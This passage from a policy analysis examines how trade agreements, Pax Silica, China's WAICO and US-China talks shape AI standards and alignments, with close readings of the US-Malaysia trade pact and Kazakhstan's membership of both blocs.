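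The memorandum takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, so cooperation on measuring AI formally depended on talks about tariffs and market access. In December 2025 the United States suspended the technology deal. American officials were unhappy with the trade talks, including Britain's position on food standards and its digital services tax.

The suspension suggests that the AI clause was worth very little. The two institutes had agreed to work together in April 2024, well before the deal, and they published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 seven months after the suspension. The partnership evidently didn't need the deal, although the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) had said the deal "strengthens and refocuses" it.

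The effects of the other two deals are harder to see. Japan's institute tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in October 2026, but it published that work alone. South Korea's institute studied data leaks with Singapore. South Korea's deal also didn't protect it from trade pressure. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to raise the tariff on South Korea from 15% to 25% because its parliament hadn't passed a law implementing a separate trade and investment deal.

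### What Malaysia and Cambodia promised

The American agreements on reciprocal trade require much more. Malaysia and Cambodia signed the first two in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, and other countries followed, including Argentina and Indonesia in February 2026. Washington offered lower tariffs than it had threatened. Malaysia's rate was 19%, compared with the 24% President Trump had announced in April 2025.

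The main text of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), as published by The American Presidency Project, does not mention artificial intelligence. Article 2.2, on standards, requires Malaysia to admit American goods that meet American or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements". An American medical scanner with AI software could therefore enter Malaysia without a second round of tests. The United States makes no matching promise about Malaysian goods, whereas its 1998 agreement with the European Community provided for mutual recognition.

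Under Article 2.2, a Malaysian regulator could accept products built to either American or Chinese standards, and Malaysia doesn't have to make its own companies adopt the American ones. The negotiators wrote a stricter rule for food and farm products, but not for digital technology. That rule, Article 2.3, bars Malaysia from making agreements with other countries that include technical standards incompatible with American or international ones, or that otherwise disadvantage American exports.

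Article 3.4 could affect AI safety more than the clause on standards. It bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. Regulators may still demand source code or an algorithm for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". If an American model caused an accident, Malaysia could probably inspect it. If Malaysia required every developer to submit a model's weights for testing before release, an American company could object that this was a condition of doing business and that no specific investigation was under way. The outcome is uncertain because nobody has tested whether weights count as proprietary knowledge or whether a routine safety test counts as an examination. The rule doesn't apply to government purchasing, so a ministry could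 insist on such tests for the models it buys.

The economic security clauses in Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States caused the most controversy in Malaysia. Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports from a third country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. Former trade minister Azmin Ali called this the agreement's "most damaging clause" and said it would force Malaysia to take Washington's side. Zafrul Aziz, who negotiated the agreement, replied that Malaysia only had to discuss such measures and act "if necessary" on shared concerns. The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* reported both views.

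The text partly supports each of them. Article 5.1 does refer to "a shared economic or national security concern", and a timetable has to be acceptable to both governments, which gives Malaysia ways to delay. But the operative word is "shall", and the article doesn't contain "if necessary".

Article 5.2 directly affects AI chips. Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and make sure its companies don't undermine them. It must also cooperate with the aim of restricting its citizens' dealings with companies on the American Entity List, which includes Huawei. In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when administering its export controls.

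Malaysia also accepted some limits on its agreements with other countries. It must consult Washington, but doesn't need its permission, before signing a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If Malaysia signs a new bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement with a country that jeopardizes those interests, and consultations fail, the United States may end its own agreement with Malaysia and restore the April 2025 tariff.

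Cambodia's agreement follows much the same model, including the acceptance of American standards and a threat to end the deal over agreements with third countries. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, included the question of whether Cambodia had got better terms in its list of frequently asked questions.

### Do standards come with an American AI package?

The United States also tries to spread its AI standards by selling AI. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), a July executive order published in the Federal Register, created the American AI Exports Program. President Trump wanted American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. The International Trade Administration, which runs the programme, reports that an under secretary of commerce later spoke of building global AI on "American technology, standards, and values".

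The order defines a "full-stack" package as one with five layers:

- hardware, including chips, data centre storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for those models
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) covers standards under the fourth layer rather than as a separate layer. It required each group of companies to name the American cybersecurity standards its package would meet, "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market", so a package for Europe could presumably rely on European rules. It did not require the companies to use a CAISI test or any other standard for evaluating what a model can do, or the buyer's government to change its regulations.

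The agency was much stricter about who could take part. A package can't include Chinese companies, companies anywhere under Chinese ownership or control, or firms from other countries of concern as members, subcontractors or local partners. It also can't include an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, even if an American company maintains it. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value.

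These rules exclude China from the package, but they don't stop the buyer's country from using Chinese AI elsewhere. One ministry could buy an American package for its hospitals while another ran a Chinese model, and the call for proposals would not invalidate either purchase.

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that the sellers get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase lets companies apply for support on single deals without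 offering all five layers, which makes a sale even less likely to include a complete set of American standards.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned that the government might approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway. If so, a purchase would show only that the buyer wanted the technology, not where it stood politically. The agency did give preference to markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a rival's. That is sensible commercial policy, but the more undecided countries it wins over, the less a purchase reveals about allegiance.

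### How the clauses compare

| Agreement | How binding | Safety or market access | Does it exclude a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreement on technical barriers | Binding, but a loser can stall a case by appealing | Market access for goods, with room for safety rules | No |
| DEPA's AI article | In force, but members only have to try | Safe and responsible use, in general terms | No; China has applied |
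| ASEAN digital agreement | Meant to be binding; members planned to sign in 2026 | Mainly market access | No |
| EU digital trade agreement with Singapore | Binding on data and source code | Mainly market access, but regulators may inspect code | No |
| US technology deals with the UK, Japan and South Korea | Not binding | Measuring and testing advanced models | Not formally, but Washington chose only allies |
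| US–Malaysia trade agreement | Binding once in force; Malaysia had not decided on ratification by July 2026 | Market access and economic security | Not outright, but some new agreements risk a penalty |
| American AI Exports Program | Conditions on sellers | Market access, plus cybersecurity | Bars Chinese firms from packages, not from the buyer's market |

None of these agreements contains a binding promise about the safety of frontier AI. Trade negotiators can easily exchange a lower tariff for fewer product tests because both governments know what they are getting. A promise on frontier AI would need an agreed test and an agreed level of acceptable risk, and even the safety institutes haven't agreed on that level.

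The table also gives reason to doubt that trade agreements are dividing the world into rival sets of AI standards. The clauses that come closest to excluding China concern chips, companies and new trade deals, so a country could accept all of them and still use a Chinese safety test.

### Malaysia after the signing

The US trade office called the Malaysian deal "legally binding" in its announcement, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. But the deal takes effect only 60 days after both governments certify that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. On 20 February 2026, before it had taken effect, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind President Trump's tariffs didn't authorise them. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* argues that the ruling removed the legal basis of the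 entire agreement.

Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, seemed to agree, calling the agreement "null and void" in March (The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026)). Yet he acknowledged that Washington had sent no official notice of this (The Star's *Govt yet to receive official notice from US on ART status* (2026)). Five opposition MPs had sued over the agreement, and in June the government applied to strike out the suit (The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026)). In July Johari promised to consult MPs before any decision on ratification (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)).

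By November Johari was relying on the agreement. The United States had begun replacing the cancelled tariffs under other laws and was proposing new duties on 14 economies because of excess industrial capacity, and it indicated a range of 18% to 25% for Malaysia. Johari answered that the agreement capped the total at 19% (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027*, 2026). On 1 December he told parliament that adding an 18% duty to an existing 10% duty over forced labour would bring the total to 28% (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026).

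That would be higher than the 24% Malaysia had signed the agreement to avoid. Malaysia's legal argument is also weak. Under Article 7.4, nothing in the agreement prevents either side from imposing additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices or protect its security. Even if the agreement were in force, the United States could say that the new duties served one of those purposes.

Malaysia's changing position suggests that it signed mainly for market access. After the court ruling, the United States charged a flat 10% worldwide, so countries that had signed nothing paid the same rate as Malaysia, and its minister declared the agreement dead. When new tariffs looked likely, he found it useful again. A government that had signed out of loyalty would have had less reason to change its mind each time tariffs changed. But the promises may have helped Malaysia. In July its 10% rate was lower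 than its regional rivals' and depended on promised forced-labour reforms, according to *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026). The agreement includes a promise to ban imports made with forced labour.

Malaysia has also kept up its ties with China. Two days after the signing, ASEAN, which Malaysia chaired that year, signed an upgraded free trade agreement with China in the same city, with new chapters on the digital economy and on standards. The upgrade is regional, so it falls outside the American clause on new bilateral agreements. Malaysia has been a partner country of BRICS, the group that includes China and Russia, since January 2025. When Johari defended the 19% cap to reporters in November 2026, he was at an event for the Chinese carmaker BYD's assembly plant in Malaysia.

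Malaysia's telecoms networks also use both Western and Chinese suppliers. Ericsson equipped the country's first 5G network, while U Mobile, which is building the second, chose Huawei and ZTE. The government has been more cautious about AI. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei chips, but the government withdrew the announcement within about a day. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of advanced American AI chips, so it was already cooperating with American chip controls three months before it signed the trade agreement promising to do so.

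Beijing still took the agreement as a sign of where Malaysia stood. In November 2025 China's commerce ministry told Malaysian officials it had grave concerns about parts of the text. China was reacting to promises that Malaysia hadn't ratified and might never carry out, much as American officials later reacted to Kazakhstan's two memberships.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considered the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report certain information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre abroad that will supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Countries that tolerate evasion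 could face import restrictions or stricter chip controls.

The list of five doesn't match allegiance to the United States. Thailand is an American treaty ally, Singapore is a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, and Malaysia and Indonesia had signed reciprocal trade agreements. American officials were evidently more interested in where chips ended up than in what governments had signed. That may be good security policy, but it gives other countries less reason to make concessions to show allegiance.

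Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. Johari told operators to comply with the new rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects and was looking into alleged re-exports (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It also asked Washington which companies were importing advanced Nvidia chips, so that it could stop the chips from being re-exported (AsiaOne, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026).

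Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has accepted the US chip export rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Those investors include Chinese companies, some of which also rent large amounts of computing power in Malaysia. Tens of thousands of Malaysian jobs could be affected, and within days Anwar had told two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the damage, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

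## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Malaysia put its promises about chips and export controls into a trade agreement. The members of Pax Silica have promised one another less, in non-binding documents. China's alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is based on a treaty, but the treaty seems to impose few obligations on the countries that sign it. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* reports that maps of a "new Cold War" began to circulate online in August 2026. The maps have some basis, since few countries belong to both groups, but AI safety standards take up very little of either group's founding text.

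### What Pax Silica's members signed

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration alongside the United States, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates soon became the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). India, Finland and Sweden followed.

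Pax Silica's biggest expansion came at a summit in Washington in June 2026. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, lists the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama among the newcomers. ITIF, a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories in August in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two counts agree if the EU is the 25th signatory and Taiwan takes part without having signed.

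The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and mostly about supply chains. Members encourage partnerships in eight areas, including minerals, energy, semiconductors and "frontier foundation models". They want to depend less on unreliable suppliers, respond together to dumping, screen investments more carefully and work together to protect sensitive technology. The text doesn't name China. It calls trustworthy AI systems essential, but the words "safety" and "standard" don't appear in it, and it contains nothing about testing models or accepting another country's test results.

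People have disagreed about whether Pax Silica is about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Indian media treated it as a semiconductor group, and that some observers called it a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department has always said it is about AI. Both descriptions fit the declaration, which treats AI as something to build, sell and protect.

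At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate text that comes closer to AI policy, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which American officials call the AI Opportunity Statement. The signatories favour "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research on energy and minerals, easier flows of venture capital and wider access to computing power, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

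A government that took this commitment seriously might hesitate to require safety tests before a model's release. Helberg described the American position as "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" in a speech that New India Abroad covered. But the EU's AI Act remained in force after the EU joined Pax Silica, and a vague preference for growth leaves any government plenty of room to regulate.

At the June summit, Helberg spoke of viewing danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). He added that the United States was carefully managing the release of its most advanced models so that attackers couldn't use them against its partners. Such attacks are a real safety concern about frontier AI, but Washington handles it by deciding who gets a model and when.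 The members haven't agreed on a way to measure the danger.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, Helberg hosted a "Founders Retreat" where ten governments signed a second, more demanding text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

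Some reports give nine signatories instead of ten. Many refer to "the US and nine others", which makes ten. But *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times, lists nine including the United States and leaves out Singapore. The State Department's list includes Singapore, so ten is correct.

The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. None of them focuses mainly on testing models. The security and resilience group is about protecting technology from theft and disruption, and the innovation policy group could touch on safety rules if it discusses what regulation should look like.

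ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the declaration covers. Under its definitions, "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and technical knowledge, and also the parts, raw materials and methods that go into making them. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The declaration doesn't create a common list of controlled goods or a binding regime for exports to China.

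Several EU members asked for clearer criteria because they feared that Washington could later use those broad definitions to press for new restrictions. Member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate only on 11 November, and it didn't get permission to sign in time for the ceremony. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the Commission to sign the following week. They had probably not signed by 25 November, when Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted the United States and nine others as signatories. Bureaucracy Times listed the same ten on 3 December, but its article carried a 17 November dateline, so it is weaker evidence.

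The Trump administration also wanted the declaration to refer to "Super Intelligence", its new official term for AI, while the Commission wanted a note explaining that the EU took this to mean artificial intelligence, the term defined in European law. The final text includes such a footnote for "some participants". The United States got its preferred vocabulary, as it had with the safety institutes' network, but this time the Europeans negotiated a way to keep their own.

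The Europeans' hesitation over the second declaration is more informative than their signatures in June. Signing the first had almost no consequences, and even the EU joined, although France was describing Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Tao. The second could affect what European companies may export, so governments that disliked this had a reason to wait. Some of the delay was just EU procedure, though, and a late signature from the Netherlands is not a sign of sympathy for China.

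### What WAICO's members signed

China proposed a world AI organisation on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), and presented it as a response to calls from poorer countries to narrow the technological gap. No other country announced that it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

The 29 founding members included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps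 growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that put the total at 38 by mid-August.

The agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), it aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Safety is therefore one of WAICO's official aims, but the phrase sets no test and no limit on dangerous capabilities, and almost any government could accept it.

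RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's three main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source AI. Six RCC members signed the WAICO agreement, so the association is in a good position to know. The Astana Times' *Experts* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman also spoke in July of coordinating governance rules and technical standards.

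Harmonising standards could mean copying ISO's existing texts, promoting Chinese ones such as TC260's safety framework, or writing new ones together. The ministry and RCC don't mention mutual recognition in their summaries, and they don't suggest that a Brazilian regulator would have to accept a Chinese laboratory's results.

WAICO has one potential advantage over Pax Silica in writing standards. Pax Silica grows through accessions that Washington arranges, so it would have trouble meeting the WTO's rule that international standards bodies be open to all WTO members. Nine countries joined WAICO within a month of its founding, which suggests that membership is easy to get. If WAICO stays open to all countries, its standards might eventually qualify as international. However, it has not published any yet, and China can already promote its ideas through ISO.

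### Chips, minerals and models

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declarations | Treaty |
| Signatories, August 2026 | 24 countries and the EU | 38 countries |
| Main subjects | Chips, minerals, energy, logistics, investment and protecting technology | Access to AI, development, governance and open-source AI |
| Technical standards | Not in the founding declaration | Harmonisation, according to RCC |
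| Safety of AI models | Not in the founding declaration | A general aim |
| Mutual recognition of tests | No provision | Not in the official summaries |

Pax Silica is almost entirely about chips, minerals, investment and the security of supply. For its largest project so far, the State Department invited bids in August 2026 for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with proposed funding of up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times points out that the department left applicants to choose the technical standard for connecting the system to others. Washington hasn't imposed a standard even where Pax Silica needs one.

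On paper, WAICO has more to do with standards, but China mainly offers its members access to technology. President Xi Jinping has promoted Chinese open-weight models as an alternative for countries that can't afford or easily get the leading closed ones. China has also pledged 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries, according to state media. But Haidar notes that Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its best models. Countries also don't need to join WAICO to download a Chinese model.

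A government can therefore join either group without changing how it tests AI. A Pax Silica member could adopt China's safety framework without breaching the declaration, and WAICO's published aims wouldn't stop a member from using CAISI's methods.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan openly joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, when Zhaslan Madiyev, its deputy prime minister and AI minister, signed the declaration in Washington. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana, according to The Times of Central Asia.

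On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that belonging to Pax Silica could be incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment rather than a subscription, and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* includes these passages and notes that the draft never mentions China.

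The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when officials would send it or whether they would change it first. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". As of 9 September, Washington had not decided whether to send the letter, according to The Astana Times. It remained unsent in early November, and nothing since then indicates that it was sent.

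Some headlines were more definite than this. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026) said the United States was preparing to tell dozens of countries to choose, but the State Department has never publicly adopted that position.

The letter would also have been hard to apply as worded, because its objection was to groups whose expectations conflict with American ones, and it isn't obvious that WAICO has any such expectations. Pax Silica members say they will protect sensitive technology and reduce risky dependencies. WAICO's published aims don't require Kazakhstan to hand over American chips or open its data centres to Chinese companies. A conflict could develop if a WAICO project involved either, giving Washington a specific reason to object. The Times of Central Asia similarly says that whether there is a conflict depends on what Kazakhstan has agreed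 to do through WAICO and how that affects particular Pax Silica projects.

Kazakhstan kept both memberships, apparently without harming its relations with the United States. On 17 September the US consul general in Almaty, Peter Kaufman, told reporters that the relationship had "never been stronger", according to The Astana Times' *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says* (2026). Diplomats often say such things, but Kaufman also cited $17 billion in agreements that American and Kazakh companies had signed over the previous year. President Trump had invited Tokayev to the G20 summit in Miami in December, even though Kazakhstan isn't a G20 member.

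Kazakhstan's absence from the San Francisco Declaration probably wasn't a punishment. The ten signatories were the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, which had all joined months before the June summit. Argentina, Chile, Greece and Panama didn't sign in November either, and nobody takes that as a sign that they are too close to Beijing.

### Why the threat was weak

Expulsion from Pax Silica would hurt Kazakhstan much less than losing access to dollars would have hurt the banks that accepted Russia's Mir cards. Members get access to shared investment projects, but the group's dedicated fund is small and may not have any money yet. In March 2026 the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into the fund. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had provided or the department had spent. The agreements Kaufman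 cited are worth 68 times as much as the fund.

A threat to those agreements, or to Kazakhstan's supply of Nvidia chips, would be far more serious. But the United States would lose too. According to The Times of Central Asia, Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the source of 28% of the uranium that American reactor operators received that year. It also has the critical minerals that Pax Silica exists to secure. Expelling a supplier to punish it for hedging would make the group's supply chains less secure.

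Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist whom Haidar interviewed, doubts that Kazakhstan would give up cooperation with China on AI. He thinks a lot depends on how much pressure Washington is prepared to apply. So far it has applied little, and other governments can see that. An official warning that the United States never enforced might even have made double membership more attractive by showing that it had few consequences.

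Rui Ma, an analyst of China's technology industry, made a different objection to the letter within hours of the Reuters report. According to The Next Web, she argued that other countries were watching one side use supply chains as a weapon while the other promoted open technology. Her warning about how the letter would look is reasonable, but it is too kind to China, which has used its control of critical minerals to retaliate in trade disputes.

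Chinese commentators used the leak to criticize Washington. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Global Times that Washington was "drawing a digital curtain" to split the world market. The San Francisco Declaration came shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed "small circles". Science and Technology Daily used the same phrase and argued that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation.

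Beijing could easily claim to be the open side because it hadn't publicly asked Kazakhstan to leave Pax Silica. This tolerance may be tactical, since WAICO gains credibility from members that are on good terms with the United States, and an ultimatum would have undermined China's claim to openness.

### Does the low overlap mean anything?

As of September 2026, Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups. This small overlap may seem like strong evidence that the groups have divided the world between them. Without the EU, which isn't a state, the groups have 24 and 38 members. If these were drawn independently and at random from the 193 members of the United Nations, the expected overlap would be 24 × 38 / 193, or about 4.7, and an overlap of one or none would happen only about 3% of the time.

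Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the separation between the memberships. The calculation doesn't show whether that separation comes from pressure by the new groups or from alliances, trade and geography that existed long before them.

A small change to the assumptions makes this clear. Suppose that 60 of the 193 states have close security ties to the United States, and that 21 of Pax Silica's 24 countries come from those 60. Suppose WAICO draws only 3 of its 38 from the same 60. Within each set of countries, the two groups still recruit independently, and neither forbids joining the other. The expected overlap is then

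21 × 3 / 60 + 3 × 35 / 133 ≈ 1.8.

An overlap of one or none would now happen about 40% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how a nearly clean split can appear without anybody enforcing it.

Comparisons with older groups support this explanation. The table covers only states, so it leaves out the EU, and it counts only known signatories. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is a security and economic group that China and Russia founded with four Central Asian countries in 2001.

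| Groups compared | Expected overlap if independent | Known overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica and WAICO | 4.7 | 1 |
| Network of AI safety institutes and Pax Silica | 1.1 | 6 |
| Network of AI safety institutes and WAICO | 1.8 | 0 |
| SCO and WAICO | 2.0 | 9 |
| SCO and Pax Silica | 1.2 | 2 |

Six of the nine states that DataGuidance lists as founders of the network of AI safety institutes later founded Pax Silica: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU belongs to both. These governments were therefore already working together on AI before Pax Silica. The pattern is loose, however, because Canada is absent from Pax Silica. Bean reports complaints that the group had excluded Canada and Mexico, two of America's closest economic partners.

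The zero in the table is less certain than the other figures because Kenya, which belongs to the network, may be among the ten African founders of WAICO that AsiaOne reports but does not name. If it is, the overlap would be one, still below the expected number.

WAICO's tie to older groups is even clearer. All of the SCO's ten members except India have signed the WAICO agreement. The SCO's leaders have also endorsed closer coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards" for AI, in a text that Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces. The Chinese spokesman described WAICO's work in almost the same terms.

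Membership in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation didn't keep countries out of Pax Silica. Two members, India and Kazakhstan, joined, which is slightly more than chance would predict. India has a border dispute with China and a large technology industry that sells to Americans, and Kazakhstan has minerals that the United States wants.

The two groups also attract different members because they offer different things. Pax Silica was likely to attract countries that make chips, finance data centres or mine minerals, while WAICO appeals more to countries that have little advanced AI and want access to it. Japan, which has no great need for Chinese training places, and Togo, which has no chip industry to protect, might have made the same choices even if the United States and China had been on excellent terms.

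So the low overlap is weak evidence that the groups themselves have forced any country to choose between them. Better evidence would be a country leaving one group after joining the other, or declining an invitation it had previously wanted, but neither has happened publicly.

### Countries that keep their options open

The Shanghai conference that followed the WAICO signing drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Only 29 countries had signed, so most of those attending can't have been signatories. Attending required little of a government and let it hear what China was offering without making Washington suspicious.

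Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO, had signed a trade agreement with the United States five months earlier. The United States has designated both Brazil, another founder, and Pakistan, which also signed on to WAICO, as major non-NATO allies. Vietnam joined two weeks later, though it had been among the countries most restrictive towards Huawei. None of the four has broken with the United States, and counting them as Chinese allies because they joined WAICO would ignore better evidence.

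Singapore made the opposite choice by helping found Pax Silica and signing in San Francisco. It still works with China elsewhere, including on payments and in ISO, which doesn't conflict with either Pax Silica declaration.

The Gulf states lean towards the United States on AI because they need its chips. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have signed both Pax Silica declarations, and Bahrain has signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) presents the country as a trusted partner. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced an assurance framework designed to meet Pax Silica's compliance requirements, according to Middle East AI News. Meeting those requirements takes more than a signature, since a company has to change how it works. The UAE has sided with the United States on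 advanced chips but not on everything, since it also belongs to BRICS and helped develop the mBridge payment project with China.

American policy doesn't consistently reward these choices. The chip licensing rule of November 2026 covers Indonesia and Brazil, both founders of WAICO, but also Singapore, which had signed both Pax Silica declarations. It doesn't cover Kazakhstan, whose double membership had caused the alarm.

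## The US–China talks on testing and incidents

While the United States was recruiting members for Pax Silica and China for WAICO, the two governments were also negotiating with each other about AI. Their leaders met in May, September and November 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, in general terms, to keep humans in control of military AI. The two governments haven't published a shared test, a threshold or even a definition of an incident.

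### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Their foreign ministers confirmed the following April that the two governments would hold a first dialogue on the subject, according to VOV World, the overseas service of Vietnam's state radio. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. China's foreign ministry brought officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Washington saw such talks as a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw them as one more way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had been. In Geneva, the Americans complained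 about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022, but China had not. The Lima agreement included no means of verification and required neither leader to give up anything he was known to want, which probably made it easier to reach.

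Official talks on AI stopped after May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao, who works at a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds the gap of more than two years remarkable given how fast AI was developing. Xiao thinks the two countries can cooperate in practical ways while they compete.

### From Beijing to Washington

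President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American media had reported three planned topics: AI systems that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The Wire China notes that neither government had officially confirmed the list.

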